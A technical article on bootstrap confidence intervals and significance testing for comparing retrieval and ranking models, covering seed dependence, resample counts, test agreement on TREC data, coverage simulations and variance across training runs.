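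The same seed can give different results if the software changes, since another program may use a different random number generator. Sorting the queries differently can also change the results, because the generator picks queries by their position in the file.

In SAS's *How much does a bootstrap estimate depend on the random number stream?* (2022), Rick Wicklin used 50 different seeds to bootstrap the same ten numbers, each time calculating a 90% interval for the mean from 1,000 resamples. The interval's upper end ranged from 21.36 to 22.09. All 50 intervals contained 20, so a test of whether the true mean was 20 gave the same answer every time, but the result of testing 21.5 depended on the seed.

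The same can happen at zero when comparing rankers. On the Twitter queries in *OBLIQ-IR*, training with distillation raised nDCG@10 by 0.020, with a 95% interval from −0.001 to 0.040 and a p-value of 0.056. Suppose that 0.056 is the ideal two-sided p-value, so that 2.8% of all possible resamples give a difference below zero. The interval excludes zero if fewer than 2.5% of the resamples drawn give a difference below zero. With 1,000 resamples, more than a quarter of seeds would give such an interval, and a researcher who tried ten seeds would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one "significant" result. With the 10,000 resamples that *OBLIQ-IR* used, only about 3% of seeds would give an interval that excludes zero, and with 100,000 almost none would.

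The remedy is to increase B until the conclusion no longer depends on the seed, even if a smaller B already gives a favourable result. One practical rule is to continue until the endpoint nearest zero is at least three simulation errors, or about 8σ/√B, from zero. With σ = 0.010, an endpoint at 0.0005 needs about 26,000 resamples, while one at 0.0001 needs 640,000.

A result that stays the same across seeds can still be weak evidence. An interval that begins at 0.0001 gives hardly more support for a difference than one that begins at −0.0001. When different seeds lead to different conclusions, Wicklin advises saying that the data don't settle the question and collecting more data if possible. Wicklin considers it unethical to choose the seed that gives the desired result.

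### One set of draws for the whole table

A results table usually contains more than two models. The simplest approach is to draw the B sets of queries once and calculate every model's average on each set. A table with 31 systems, as in Gruber, has 465 pairs, and the same B sets can provide the intervals for all of them.

Using the same draws for every pair in the table also keeps the comparisons consistent with one another. Suppose that on one resample model A averages 0.610, model C 0.590 and model B 0.573. A's lead over B (0.037) equals its lead over C (0.020) plus C's lead over B (0.017). If each pair had its own draws, these leads would no longer add up, and two models with almost identical scores on every query could get different verdicts against A purely because of the draws.

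Shared draws also let us count how often each model comes first, which separate pairwise intervals don't show. The count requires a score from every model on every query. Because the draws are shared, one unlucky set affects the whole table, so B still has to be large.

### What published papers use

Recent papers draw between 1,000 and 10,000 resamples, most often 10,000. That count appears in work on encoders and rerankers, in *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?* (2026), and outside ranking, for instance in *Learning after Execution with Action-Specific Credit* (Tian, Tang and Wu, 2026), which trains a model to turn images into drawing code. Earlier studies of significance tests in search drew far more. The table shows the simulation error at each count, assuming the mean difference is roughly normal with a standard error of 0.010.

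| Random draws | Simulation error of each endpoint | Relative error of a two-sided p-value of 0.05 | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0008 | 20% | Fischer and colleagues |
| 2,000 | 0.0006 | 14% | *ItColBERT* |
| 5,000 | 0.0004 | 9% | Gruber |
| 10,000 | 0.0003 | 6% | Tatar and Şener; *OBLIQ-IR*; *Active Learners as Efficient PRP Rerankers*; *CoHyDE*; *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?*; Tian and colleagues |
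| 100,000 | 0.0001 | 2% | Smucker and colleagues |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00003 | 0.6% | Urbano and colleagues |

The older studies needed more draws because they were evaluating the tests themselves. Smucker and colleagues wanted to know how closely the p-values from different tests agreed, so simulation error could have looked like disagreement. They also ran one of the tests with 20 million draws and found little change from 100,000. Urbano and colleagues examined significance levels as low as 0.001, where a small number of draws would have left very few results in the tail. For a paper that reports 95% intervals to three decimal places, 10,000 draws are enough unless an endpoint is close to zero.

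Many of the recent papers also state the seed. Fischer and colleagues use 42, as do Tatar and Şener. Tian and colleagues use 20260914 for the bootstrap and 20260823 for training. *CoHyDE* mentions a fixed seed for its bootstrap without giving the number, so readers can't repeat the exact draws, but with 10,000 resamples a different seed would change the interval very little.

### Why saved scores are worth more than the seed

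The seed is useful only to someone who also has the per-query scores, because without them there is nothing to resample. A reader who has the scores but not the seed can run the bootstrap with any seed and get nearly the same interval. They can also increase B if the result is borderline, calculate a t interval instead, or check whether a few queries account for most of the gap.

Fischer and colleagues save every per-query score from each evaluation run, along with the run's settings, so they can recalculate paired tests later, even between runs recorded months apart, and compare a new model with an old one without rerunning the old one. Tatar and Şener also kept the scores for each query, and checked them and the saved rankings against a standard scoring library. A file for 300 queries and two models needs only 600 scores and the query identifiers, so it is small enough to publish with the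 paper.

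## How the method performs on archived and simulated results

A 95% interval should contain the true difference between two models in 95% of comparisons. Checking this directly would require hundreds of benchmarks with fresh queries of the same kind, and knowing the true difference. Instead, some researchers apply several statistical tests to archived results and see whether the tests agree. Others simulate scores for pairs of systems whose true difference they have set, and count the mistakes. Most of this work suggests that the bootstrap is slightly overconfident when a benchmark has few queries.

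### Five tests on one pair of systems

Many of the archived results come from TREC, a series of evaluations organised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. In each round, research groups search the same corpus for the same queries, often 50 of them, and submit ranked lists known as *runs*. Smucker and colleagues illustrate their comparison of tests with two runs from the third TREC, scoring each query by average precision. For each relevant document, this measure takes the proportion of documents that are relevant from the top of the list down to that document, or 0 if the system missed it, and then averages these values.

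System A averaged 0.258 over the 50 queries and system B averaged 0.206. The difference of 0.052 is about a quarter of B's score, but its p-value depends heavily on the significance test.

| Test | What it uses from each query | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | Size and direction of the difference | 0.0107 |
| Permutation | Size and direction of the difference | 0.0138 |
| Paired t | Size and direction of the difference | 0.0153 |
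| Wilcoxon signed-rank | Rank of the difference by size, and direction | 0.0560 |
| Sign | Direction only | 0.3222 |

The *permutation test*, which Smucker and colleagues call the randomization test, assumes that the two systems are identical. On one query, A scored 0.499 and B scored 0.577. Under this assumption, the scores were equally likely to have the opposite labels, which would reverse the sign of the difference. There are 2⁵⁰ ways to assign the labels across fifty queries, so Smucker and colleagues tried 100,000 at random. The mean difference was −0.052 or lower in 689 of them and 0.052 or higher in 691, giving a p-value of 1,380/100,000, or 0.0138. With few queries, a computer can try every assignment. In the earlier ten-query example, only 4 of the 1,024 assignments give a gap of at least 0.040 in either direction, so the exact p-value is 0.004.

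The bootstrap test draws queries with replacement, as the percentile interval does, and then shifts the resampled differences to centre on zero. Its p-value is the fraction of shifted differences at least as far from zero as the observed difference, 0.052. A resampled difference that was below zero before the shift is more than 0.052 below zero after it. So if the resampled differences are roughly symmetric, the test gives p < 0.05 in almost the same cases as the 95% percentile interval excludes zero. Studies of the "bootstrap-shift test" are therefore good evidence about the interval too.

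The sign test counts wins and ignores their margins. A beat B on 29 of the 50 queries, and a fair coin gives a split at least that uneven about a third of the time. But A's wins were larger than its losses, which is why its mean is higher. The test's result also depends on what counts as a tie. When Smucker and colleagues treated differences under 0.01 as ties, A won 25 of the other 43 queries and the p-value was 0.3604. With a cut-off of 0.05, the p-value fell to 0.0987.

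The Wilcoxon test uses part of the information about margins. It ranks the differences from smallest to largest, ignoring their direction, and adds up the ranks of the queries that A won. Suppose there are 50 differences, A's two largest wins are by 0.50 and 0.25, and every loss is smaller than 0.25. Those wins get ranks 50 and 49, although one adds twice as much to the mean as the other. Wilcoxon designed the test in the 1940s to save arithmetic, when shuffling labels 100,000 times was impractical. Since a results table reports the difference between two means, a test based on wins or ranks can easily contradict it.

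### Agreement across 18,820 pairs

Smucker and colleagues ran the same tests on 18,820 pairs of runs from five rounds of TREC. They excluded the pairs for which every test gave a p-value below 0.0001, because those systems are easy to tell apart without a test. On the remaining 11,986 pairs, the root mean square difference between the bootstrap and t-test p-values was 0.007. It was also 0.007 between the permutation test and the t-test, and 0.011 between the permutation test and the bootstrap. The Wilcoxon p-values differed from all three by about 0.15, and the sign test p-values by about 0.26.

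With 50 queries, a researcher will usually reach the same conclusion with the bootstrap, the permutation test or the t test. However, Smucker and colleagues found that when p-values were low, the bootstrap's were systematically smaller than those from the other two tests. Adding 0.005 to every bootstrap p-value brought them closer to the others. The researchers suspected that their own implementation might be at fault. Two years later, in *Agreement Among Statistical Significance Tests for Information Retrieval Evaluation*, Smucker, Allan and Carterette repeated the comparison with as few as 10 queries. The tests agreed less, and the bootstrap again tended to give smaller p-values.

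Agreement between tests can't show which of them is right, because counting a test's errors requires knowing whether the systems truly differ. Urbano and colleagues illustrate this with an absurd test that returns one minus the permutation test's p-value. It would constantly disagree with the permutation test, yet it would give false positives just as rarely when two systems are truly equal.

### How often an interval contains the true mean

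*Computing Confidence Intervals for Common IR Measures* (Soboroff, 2014) checks confidence intervals for single systems against a known true mean. Soboroff treated a run's scores, for example its 50 average precision scores, as the entire population, so their mean was the true mean. For each run, Soboroff drew 50 of the scores with replacement 1,000 times, calculated a 95% interval from each draw and checked whether it contained the true mean. The proportion of intervals that contain the true mean is called the *coverage*, and for a 95% interval it should be 0.95.

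Soboroff applied the method to nearly 700 runs from eight test collections with 50 to 150 queries each. Percentile intervals and ordinary t intervals both had an average coverage of 0.94 to 0.95. On one run that Soboroff describes in detail, the percentile interval did somewhat better, with coverage of 0.94 against 0.919 for the t interval.

Coverage was much worse for some very poor runs, which scored zero on most queries. A draw from such a run can be all zeros, and the interval then has no width. If only one of 50 queries scores above zero, a draw misses that query with probability (49/50)⁵⁰, or 36%, so coverage can't exceed 64%. With three queries above zero, the probability of an all-zero draw is under 5%.

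These results concern the scores of one system, and Soboroff left intervals on the difference between two systems for later work. They also treat the 50 observed scores as the population, so the assumed true distribution is no more varied than the sample. Still, they show that bounded, lumpy scores don't by themselves make a percentile interval unreliable.

### Simulated queries with a known answer

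The most thorough study of pairs of systems is by Urbano and colleagues, who simulated the two systems' scores on new queries. They started from 519 TREC runs and five measures, including nDCG@20. For each pair of runs, they fitted a distribution to each system's scores and a *copula*, a function that describes how strongly the two systems' scores rise and fall together, whatever the distribution of each. They then gave both systems the same score distribution, so that their true means were equal, and kept the copula. Any significant difference in the simulated scores was therefore a Type I error (a false positive).

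They repeated this about 1.7 million times for each combination of score and number of queries. With 50 queries and a threshold of 5%, the t and permutation tests gave a false positive 5% of the time, as they should. The bootstrap test gave one 5.9% of the time. At a threshold of 1%, its false positive rate was 1.4%.

The bootstrap test also detected real differences more often than the other tests, particularly with few queries. This is hardly an advantage, because any test can detect more differences if more false positives are allowed. For example, the t test would also have gained power with a threshold of 5.9% instead of 5%. Urbano and colleagues recommended the t test for differences between means and the permutation test for other statistics, and advised researchers to stop using the bootstrap test.

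In the same simulations, when the true difference in average precision was 0.01 and there were 50 queries, the t test found a significant difference in 9.47% of trials. About 7% of those significant results favoured the worse system. With any test, when the true difference is tiny, a significant result from a small benchmark usually overstates the difference and sometimes gets its direction wrong.

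### Where the extra errors come from

The bootstrap's excess occurs because the percentile interval has a slightly smaller standard error than the t interval and, in effect, a smaller multiplier (1.96 if the differences are roughly normal).

With 50 queries, the ratio of the two widths is

$$\sqrt{\frac{49}{50}}\times\frac{1.960}{2.010}=0.990\times0.975=0.966,$$

so the percentile interval is about 3.4% narrower than the t interval. In effect it declares a difference significant at 1.94 standard errors rather than 2.01. If the differences are normal and the true gap is zero, a t statistic passes 1.94 in either direction 5.8% of the time. The same calculation comes close to every error rate that Urbano and colleagues report for the bootstrap at 50 queries.

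| Test | Intended error rate | Predicted from the narrowness | Found in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sided | 5% | 5.8% | 5.9% |
| One-sided | 5% | 5.5% | 5.4% |
| Two-sided | 1% | 1.4% | 1.4% |

It also explains the p-values in the TREC example. The t test's p-value of 0.0153 corresponds to a gap of 2.51 standard errors. With the bootstrap's slightly smaller standard error, the gap becomes 2.54 standard errors, which gives a p-value of 0.0111 under the normal distribution. This is close to the 0.0107 that Smucker and colleagues obtained, so their implementation was probably fine.

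A formula in *Error estimation for quasi-Monte Carlo* (2025) gives the error for differences that aren't normal. For a 95% percentile interval on a mean, the shortfall in coverage is approximately

$$\frac{2}{n}\times0.058\times\left(3.35+0.72\,\kappa+0.37\,\gamma^2\right).$$

Here γ is the skewness, which measures how lopsided the differences are, and κ is the excess kurtosis, which measures how much heavier their tails are than a normal distribution's. Both are zero for normal data, so the formula reduces to 0.0078 at n = 50, again giving an error rate of 5.8%. *Stop Using the Wilcoxon Test* (Urbano, 2026) measured both on 53,703 pairs of TREC runs and found typical values of about 0.5 for skewness and 1.5 for excess kurtosis. With those values, the predicted error rate at 50 queries rises to 6.1%.

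The shortfall is proportional to 1/n, so it matters a lot with ten queries and very little with 300. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* also offers a correction, the *expanded percentile interval*, which takes more extreme percentiles of the same resampled differences. The next table gives the lower percentile, and the upper percentile is 100 minus the lower one. With 50 queries, for example, the interval runs from the 2.12th percentile to the 97.88th.

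| Queries | Narrower than the t interval by | Error rate of a 95% interval (normal data) | Lower percentile that corrects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 9.6% | 0.86 |
| 20 | 9% | 7.2% | 1.59 |
| 50 | 3.4% | 5.8% | 2.12 |
| 100 | 1.7% | 5.4% | 2.31 |
| 300 | 0.6% | 5.1% | 2.43 |

Hesterberg argues that the t interval is the better fit for small samples and the bootstrap for large ones, the reverse of what many people think. *On the Assessment of Bootstrap Intervals for Samples of Fixed Size* (2024) warns that practitioners who compare intervals by length may prefer a bootstrap interval merely because it is shorter. Switching from a t interval to a bootstrap interval on the same 20 queries can produce a tighter interval without adding any information about the models.

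### Skewed differences

The t test requires only that the mean difference in ranking scores be approximately normal, which averaging over dozens of queries usually achieves. The usual objection to the test is that the individual differences clearly aren't normally distributed. Researchers who worry about this often use the Wilcoxon test instead, which appears in about a quarter of papers at the main search conferences. However, it is valid for a difference in means only if the per-query differences are symmetric around their centre.

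If model A scores 0.02 lower than model B on three quarters of queries and 0.06 higher on the rest, their mean scores are equal. The Wilcoxon test still favours B because it replaces the margins with their ranks, and the higher ranks of A's wins don't fully make up for there being fewer of them. As the number of queries grows, the test becomes more likely to find a significant difference between the models.

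Urbano's simulations, which all used a true mean difference of zero and a 5% threshold, show how fast this happens. About a quarter of the TREC pairs had a skewness below 0.25, and another quarter were above 1.

| Queries | t test, skewness 1 | Wilcoxon, skewness 0.25 | Wilcoxon, skewness 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.4% | 5.2% | 9.2% |
| 500 | 5.1% | 7.7% | 45.2% |
| 5,000 | 5.0% | 32.1% | 100% |

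*Using Score Distributions to Compare Statistical Significance Tests for Information Retrieval Evaluation* (Parapar, Losada and colleagues, 2019), a simulation study, reached the opposite conclusion. It recommended the Wilcoxon and sign tests because they detected more real differences and produced few false positives. In its simulations, the bootstrap was extremely conservative, with fewer false positives than intended and less power than the other tests.

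The disagreement comes largely from what the studies simulated. Parapar and colleagues kept the queries fixed and simulated new ranked lists. For each run and query, they fitted one distribution to the system's scores for relevant documents and another to its scores for the rest. They drew scores for 1,000 documents from this model to make a ranked list, then drew again to make a second. The two lists differ only by chance, and either could be called A, so the differences are symmetric by construction, as Urbano points out. The Wilcoxon test assumes this symmetry.

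A benchmark comparison is usually meant to predict how two given systems would do on new queries, so simulating new queries seems the better match. Real differences between systems are also more skewed than those in Parapar and colleagues' design, which are symmetric when the systems are equal. Their design does resemble the case of a system whose output varies from run to run on the same queries. The symmetry doesn't explain why the bootstrap was so conservative in their study, a result they themselves found surprising.

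Skewness also affects the choice between the percentile and t intervals. When the differences have a long tail on one side, a t interval misses the true value too often in one direction and too rarely in the other, and these errors partly cancel in the overall error rate. Hesterberg argues that the error rate should be right on each side, since a paper nearly always reports which method is better, not just that the two differ. In one set of 1,664 skewed repair times, the t interval fell entirely below the true mean about 3.5% of the time instead of 2.5%. The percentile interval did so about 3.2% of the time, because its asymmetry makes about a third of the needed correction.

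For a strongly skewed population (the exponential, with skewness 2), Hesterberg found the percentile interval more accurate than the t interval with about 35 observations or more. In smaller samples, the percentile interval's narrowness hurt its accuracy more than its asymmetry helped. Both intervals converged slowly, with the t interval needing about 4,800 observations and the percentile interval about 2,400 to bring the miss rate on each side within 10% of the nominal 2.5%.

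The *bootstrap t* interval needed only 101. It calculates a t statistic on every resample and uses the percentiles of those statistics in place of critical values from a t table, which makes it attractive for skewed differences. However, Soboroff found it the worst of four methods, with a coverage of about 0.90. The two studies may not have tested the same procedure, because Soboroff describes taking the critical values from a t distribution, not from the resampled statistics.

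### Whether more queries solve the problem

The bootstrap might perform better on modern benchmarks, which are far larger than TREC's. Ihemelandu and Ekstrand (2023), in *Inference at Scale*, tested this with simulations of 25 to 20,000 queries. They used the same copula method as Urbano and colleagues, but started from 63 runs on a 6,980-query set from MS MARCO, a passage-ranking benchmark, and from recommender systems tested on up to 32,509 users.

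In Ihemelandu and Ekstrand's trials, the bootstrap gave too many false positives when there were few queries, but its error rate approached the intended one as the number of queries grew. The t and permutation tests stayed close to the intended rate at every number of queries, while the sign and Wilcoxon tests got worse as queries were added. Each setting had 10,000 trials, so an error rate of 5% had a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points. That is too imprecise to show the excess of about 0.1 points that theory predicts at 500 queries, but an excess that small has no practical importance.

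The bias fades with only a few hundred queries. At 300 queries, the size of SciFact, the predicted error rate for normal differences is 5.1%. The bias still matters for TREC-COVID, which has 50 queries, and for any result that a paper reports on a small subset, such as the 20 queries of one type.

Ihemelandu and Ekstrand found that, with large samples, nearly every comparison was significant even when the true difference was very small, so they advise researchers to report the size of the difference along with the p-value.

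Adding queries also doesn't help much if two models give the same score on almost all of them, as can easily happen with two versions of one reranker. Suppose that on 300 queries model A beats model B on four and ties on the other 296. A resample contains none of those four queries with probability (296/300)³⁰⁰, or 1.8%, and every other resample favours A. The 2.5th percentile is therefore above zero, so the percentile interval excludes zero however small the four wins are.

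The permutation test, by contrast, gives the same data a p-value of 2/16, or 0.125. Reversing the sign of a tie changes nothing, so only the four wins matter, and all four have the same sign in two of their 16 possible sign combinations. If two equally good models differ on four queries, one of them will win all four in one case out of eight. With 7,000 queries and the same four wins, about 1.8% of bootstrap resamples would still contain none of the wins. Even the t interval narrowly excludes zero if the four wins are equal in size. Without a loss, it takes six wins to bring the permutation test's p-value below 0.05.

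More queries can't correct poor relevance judgments either. *Measuring Hypothesis Testing Errors in the Evaluation of Retrieval Systems* (McKechnie, McDonald and Macdonald, 2025) compares judgments by the language model Llama 3 with human judgments on two TREC collections, using nDCG@10. It doesn't vary the statistical method, so its results aren't evidence about the bootstrap's bias. In one collection, 173 of 465 pairs of systems differed significantly under the human judgments. Under the model's judgments, about half of those differences disappeared and no false ones appeared. In the other collection, more than half of 714 significant differences disappeared and three false ones appeared. These errors are much larger than the bootstrap's extra 0.9 percentage points, and an interval calculated from the faulty judgments doesn't reveal them.

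### When to use a t interval or a permutation test

For a mean difference on fewer than about 100 queries, the paired t interval is a better default than the bootstrap interval because it has the right error rate in the simulations that resemble benchmark comparisons. At 50 queries, the two intervals lead to different conclusions mainly when the gap is between 1.94 and 2.01 standard errors, which is rare. At 10 queries, that range is 1.86 to 2.26, and many published gaps could fall inside it.

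The choice of interval seldom matters with several hundred queries. If a percentile interval on 300 queries extends 0.020 either side of the mean, correcting for its narrowness moves each end by about 0.0001, less than the simulation error from 10,000 resamples. Strong skewness is a reason to prefer the percentile interval at this size, but the bootstrap t is better still.

The expanded percentiles are a sensible adjustment to the bootstrap for a median or a ratio on a small benchmark, though Hesterberg derived them for roughly normal resampled results. A researcher who needs only a p-value can use the permutation test with the statistic the paper reports.

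The permutation test is also the safest choice when most queries are ties, because its p-value depends only on the queries where the models differ. Smucker and colleagues prefer it in general because it only reshuffles the observed results, so it does not assume that the queries are a random sample from some population. The bootstrap and the t test do make this assumption, but TREC's organisers select queries by hand, partly for the number of relevant documents. Even with the permutation test, a claim that A will do better on future queries requires a representative benchmark.

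A permutation test doesn't directly show how large the difference might be. To get an interval, one can subtract a trial value, say 0.01, from every per-query difference, rerun the test, and repeat this with other trial values. The interval consists of the values that the test doesn't reject. Strictly, this method requires the differences to be symmetric around their mean, so the interval is only approximate for skewed differences on a small benchmark.

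## What repeated training runs show

The intervals and tests described so far treat the two checkpoints as fixed. Every resample uses scores from the same two models, so if method A had a lucky training run, A will lead in nearly every resample, and the interval will be as narrow as if the method itself were better.

Only repeated training runs can reveal such luck. Few ranking papers include them, but those that do give some idea of how much scores vary between runs.

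### Five runs of one encoder

In *Why Advanced Encoders Lag on Sparse Retrieval?*, Geng and Yang (2026) studied encoders that give each text a weight for every word in a vocabulary, most of them zero. They trained their main model, ModernBERT-VT, with seed 42 and later added four more seeds to measure the spread in scores. The seed controlled the order of the training data and the starting values of the few parameters that didn't come from an earlier model. Scores here are on a scale of 0 to 100, so one point is 0.01 nDCG@10.

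| Seed | BEIR average | TREC DL-19 |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 52.44 | 73.90 |
| 1 | 52.36 | 72.93 |
| 2 | 52.38 | 73.15 |
| 3 | 52.36 | 74.73 |
| 4 | 52.35 | 73.98 |
| Standard deviation | 0.04 | 0.69 |

The BEIR average covers 13 datasets, while TREC DL-19 is a single web-search test with 43 judged queries. (The listed DL-19 scores actually give a standard deviation of 0.72, a difference too small to matter here.)

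If a rival method varies by the same amount from run to run, the difference between two independent single runs has a standard deviation √2 times that of one run, because their variances add. This is about 0.06 points on the BEIR average and 0.98 on DL-19. Training each method five times and comparing the means divides these by √5, to about 0.03 and 0.44. A one-point gap between two single runs is far larger than training variation would explain on the BEIR average, but training variation could easily produce it on DL-19. These figures hold the queries fixed, so they exclude the additional uncertainty from the choice of queries.

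Geng and Yang conclude that their gains are not due to the seed, citing the small spreads on BEIR and MS MARCO. BERT, an older encoder trained once in the same way, scored 50.6 on BEIR and 72.8 on DL-19. ModernBERT-VT's five-run means are 1.8 and 0.9 points higher. If BERT varies as much from run to run as ModernBERT-VT, the standard errors of these gaps are 0.04 and 0.76 points. Their conclusion is convincing for BEIR, but the lead on DL-19 is only 1.2 standard errors.

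The same paper also reports on chemistry encoders trained on only 200,000 query-document pairs. On one chemistry test, the standard deviation over five runs ranged from 1.0 to 8.1 points, depending on the vocabulary. A vocabulary of 40,000 entries averaged 75.6 and one of 50,000 averaged 73.7. That gap is about one standard error, so the apparent peak at 40,000 may be due to chance. On a second chemistry test, a vocabulary of 10,000 entries scored 7.0 points higher than one of 20,000, a gap of more than five standard errors.

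### Seed spread and bootstrap intervals side by side

*From Transcription to Semantic Corpus Analysis* (de la Selle, 2026), a study of Latin and Ancient Greek, reports both kinds of uncertainty for the same model. De la Selle trained encoders to find the Bible verse that a sentence by Augustine quotes or alludes to. The best model ranked a correct verse first for 61% of 1,189 sentences. The 95% bootstrap interval ran from 58% to 63%, and the standard deviation over three training seeds was 2.9 points.

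On this measure, the training run contributed about four times as much variance as the choice of sentences. De la Selle describes the seed spread as similar in size to the bootstrap half-widths, which are about 3 points. A 95% half-width is about two standard errors, so the standard error from the choice of sentences is only about 1.4 points, half the standard deviation between seeds.

In another of the study's comparisons, the two kinds of uncertainty lead to different conclusions. AUC-ROC is the probability that a sentence with a biblical reuse scores higher than one without. A model trained to reconstruct damaged sentences (TSDAE) had an AUC-ROC of 0.90, and a model trained by contrasting sentences (CSE) had 0.87. Their bootstrap intervals don't overlap, so these two checkpoints differ. However, the CSE model's AUC-ROC had a standard deviation of 0.013 between seeds. If TSDAE varies equally,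 the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 0.018, and the gap of 0.03 is only about 1.6 times that. Training TSDAE repeatedly required too many resources, so its actual spread is unknown.

Three runs also give only a very rough estimate of the spread. If the scores are normally distributed, a standard deviation of 2.9 points from three runs is compatible with a true value from 1.5 to 18. Five runs narrow the range considerably, but the standard deviation of 0.69 on DL-19 could still reflect a true value between 0.4 and 2.0.

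### A second seed for CoHyDE

*CoHyDE*, which alternates between training a query rewriter and an encoder, reports full results for a second seed. Its test queries need tools from one domain (G1), several domains in one category (G2), or different categories (G3). Each query also has a vaguer version in everyday language. The table shows the gain in nDCG@5 points over the strongest baseline, an encoder trained without the rewriter.

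| Queries | Number | Gain, seed 0 | Gain, seed 123 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard G1 | 593 | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| Standard G2 | 399 | 1.9 | 5.2 |
| Standard G3 | 100 | 3.0 | 0.4 |
| Vague G1 | 593 | 4.7 | 3.4 |
| Vague G2 | 399 | 8.0 | 7.0 |
| Vague G3 | 100 | 6.2 | 5.9 |

The gains on vague queries hold up well across seeds. On standard queries, the method is ahead with both seeds, but the size of the gain in any one group is unreliable. G3 has the largest standard-query gain with seed 0 and almost none with seed 123, so a paper that used only one of these seeds would have reported a very different G3 result depending on which it chose.

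*CoHyDE* presents it as reassuring that its two seeds differ by less than the half-widths of its bootstrap intervals, which are about 2, 3 and 5 to 6 points for the three groups. However, the 3.3-point difference on standard G2 slightly exceeds its half-width. More importantly, this is the wrong comparison, because the half-width measures how much scores depend on the choice of queries, and both seeds were tested on the same queries. Whether training variation is small enough to ignore depends on its size relative to the claimed gain.

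The second seed also applies only to the alternating stage of training. Both runs started from the same warmed-up encoder and rewriter, and that encoder is also the baseline. The comparison therefore shows how reliably the alternating stage improves on this starting point, but not how much the starting point would vary across seeds.

### A noise floor from neighbouring checkpoints

When a second training run is too expensive, a researcher can compare checkpoints from the same run. *ItColBERT* scores three checkpoints, saved at steps 4,750, 5,000 and 5,222 of its first training stage, on a set of 200 Italian queries. Their nDCG@10 scores were 0.2982, 0.2992 and 0.3011. *ItColBERT* treats any difference smaller than this range, about 0.003, as no result.

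A floor of this kind can rule out tiny differences, but a difference larger than the floor isn't necessarily real. The three checkpoints share the same starting weights, the same data order and nearly all of their training. The learning rate was also falling towards zero by then, so the weights could change only slightly. Scores can change much more within one run. In the next training stage, checkpoints 2,000 steps apart scored 0.496, 0.438 and 0.484 on a smaller in-training test. *ItColBERT* states that the variation between seeds is certainly larger than the floor and that nobody has measured it.

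Later in the same paper, a model trained on longer documents beat its counterpart by 0.029, almost ten times the floor. The p-value was 0.35 because that comparison used only 104 queries. A difference larger than the floor could therefore still be due to luck in the choice of queries.

### Twenty-five encoders from 25 starting points

The largest set of retrained encoders comes from an older paper by Goldfarb-Tarrant, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024). *MultiContrievers* used the same recipe to train an encoder from each of the 25 versions of BERT that Sellam and colleagues had released. Each encoder had its own starting weights and data order. Training one took about two and a half days on 32 GPUs.

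The encoders reached almost the same accuracy on the training task, but their scores on BEIR datasets often differed widely. On ArguAna, where the task is to find the counterargument to an argument, 20 of them beat the original published encoder, by up to 6.3 points. On half the datasets, the difference between seeds could exceed the gain from additional training on human-labelled data.

The best and worst seeds also differed between datasets. The encoder with the best overall average came first on only one dataset, and the runner-up came first on none. Seed 5 was the best on SciFact and the worst on SCIDOCS, a citation prediction task. If one of these encoders had been a new method and another its baseline, which one looked better could have depended on the choice of dataset.

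Given this pattern, a seed's good result on one dataset is a poor reason to expect it to do well on another. The pattern doesn't mean that each seed is consistently better on certain topics, because even if all 24 encoders were equally good, chance alone would make different ones rank first on different datasets.

One encoder, trained with seed 13, had normal training curves but scored only 2 to 20 points on every dataset. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues retrained it three times from the same starting weights, twice with a new data order, and it failed each time. They left it out of their analysis, so the spreads above describe only the 24 encoders that worked.

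Hofstätter and colleagues, by contrast, reported only a small spread between training runs of TAS-Balanced, an encoder they introduced in 2021.

### Why the spreads differ so much

The spreads range from 0.04 points to more than 8, partly because the studies changed different things between runs.

| Study and test | What changed between runs | Runs | Spread in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geng and Yang, BEIR average | Data order, some starting values | 5 | SD 0.04 |
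| Geng and Yang, DL-19 | Data order, some starting values | 5 | SD 0.69 |
| De la Selle, correct verse first | Batches, random dropout of units | 3 | SD 2.9 |
| *CoHyDE*, six query groups | Alternating stage only | 2 | Gap of 0.3 to 3.3 |
| *ItColBERT*, long documents | Training step only | 3 | Range 0.3 |

Starting weights seem to matter a great deal. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues took their best seed, their worst and one in between, and trained five more encoders from each, changing only the data order. On average, the starting weights affected quality more than the data order did, though a lucky order could still produce the best score. Most researchers download one pretrained model and use it for every run, so their measured spread leaves out this source of variation.

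The spread between runs also depends on the benchmark. Averaging over 13 datasets cancels much of the variation, because a run that does slightly worse on one dataset often does slightly better on another. If the runs' deviations were independent across datasets, a spread of 0.04 in the average would correspond to about 0.14 on a typical dataset. DL-19 has only 43 queries, so a few changed rankings can move its mean noticeably. The verse-finding score varies more than nDCG because it gives each sentence either full credit or none.

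The amount of training is another likely cause. The sparse encoder with the tiny BEIR spread trained on a teacher model's scores for 150,000 steps, whereas the chemistry encoders had far less data and the Latin encoder trained on a few thousand sentences for about a minute or less. No study here varied the amount of data while holding everything else fixed, so this explanation is a guess. Whatever the cause, the spread measured with one training recipe on one test is a poor guide to the spread with a different recipe or test.

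### The variance with queries and seeds

The pieces fit together in one formula. Suppose each method has S training runs, all tested on the same n queries, and the runs of the two methods are independent. Write the score of one run on one query as

$$\text{score} = \text{method mean} + \text{query effect} + \text{run effect} + \text{run-by-query effect}.$$

The query effect is how far the method's average score on that query, over many runs, lies from its overall mean. The run effect makes one run better or worse on all queries alike, and the run-by-query effect is the remainder, such as a run that happens to handle one question badly. The variance of the difference between the two methods' means is then

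$$\mathrm{Var}=\frac{\sigma_Q^2}{n}+\frac{2\sigma_T^2}{S}+\frac{2\sigma_E^2}{nS}.$$

Here $\sigma_Q^2$ is the variance across queries of the difference between the two methods' query effects, so it already includes the benefit of pairing. The run effect has variance $\sigma_T^2$ and the run-by-query effect has variance $\sigma_E^2$, and the formula uses the same value of each for both methods.

Adding queries or runs shrinks the run-by-query term. Adding queries also shrinks the query term, but only adding runs shrinks the run term, $2\sigma_T^2/S$, which is the term a bootstrap over queries omits.

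Take $\sigma_Q=0.14$, $\sigma_T=0.006$ and $\sigma_E=0.07$, which are invented but plausible values for nDCG@10.

| Queries | Runs per method | True standard error | Standard error from resampling queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 0.0130 | 0.0099 |
| 300 | 5 | 0.0093 | 0.0085 |
| 3,000 | 1 | 0.0090 | 0.0031 |
| 3,000 | 5 | 0.0046 | 0.0027 |

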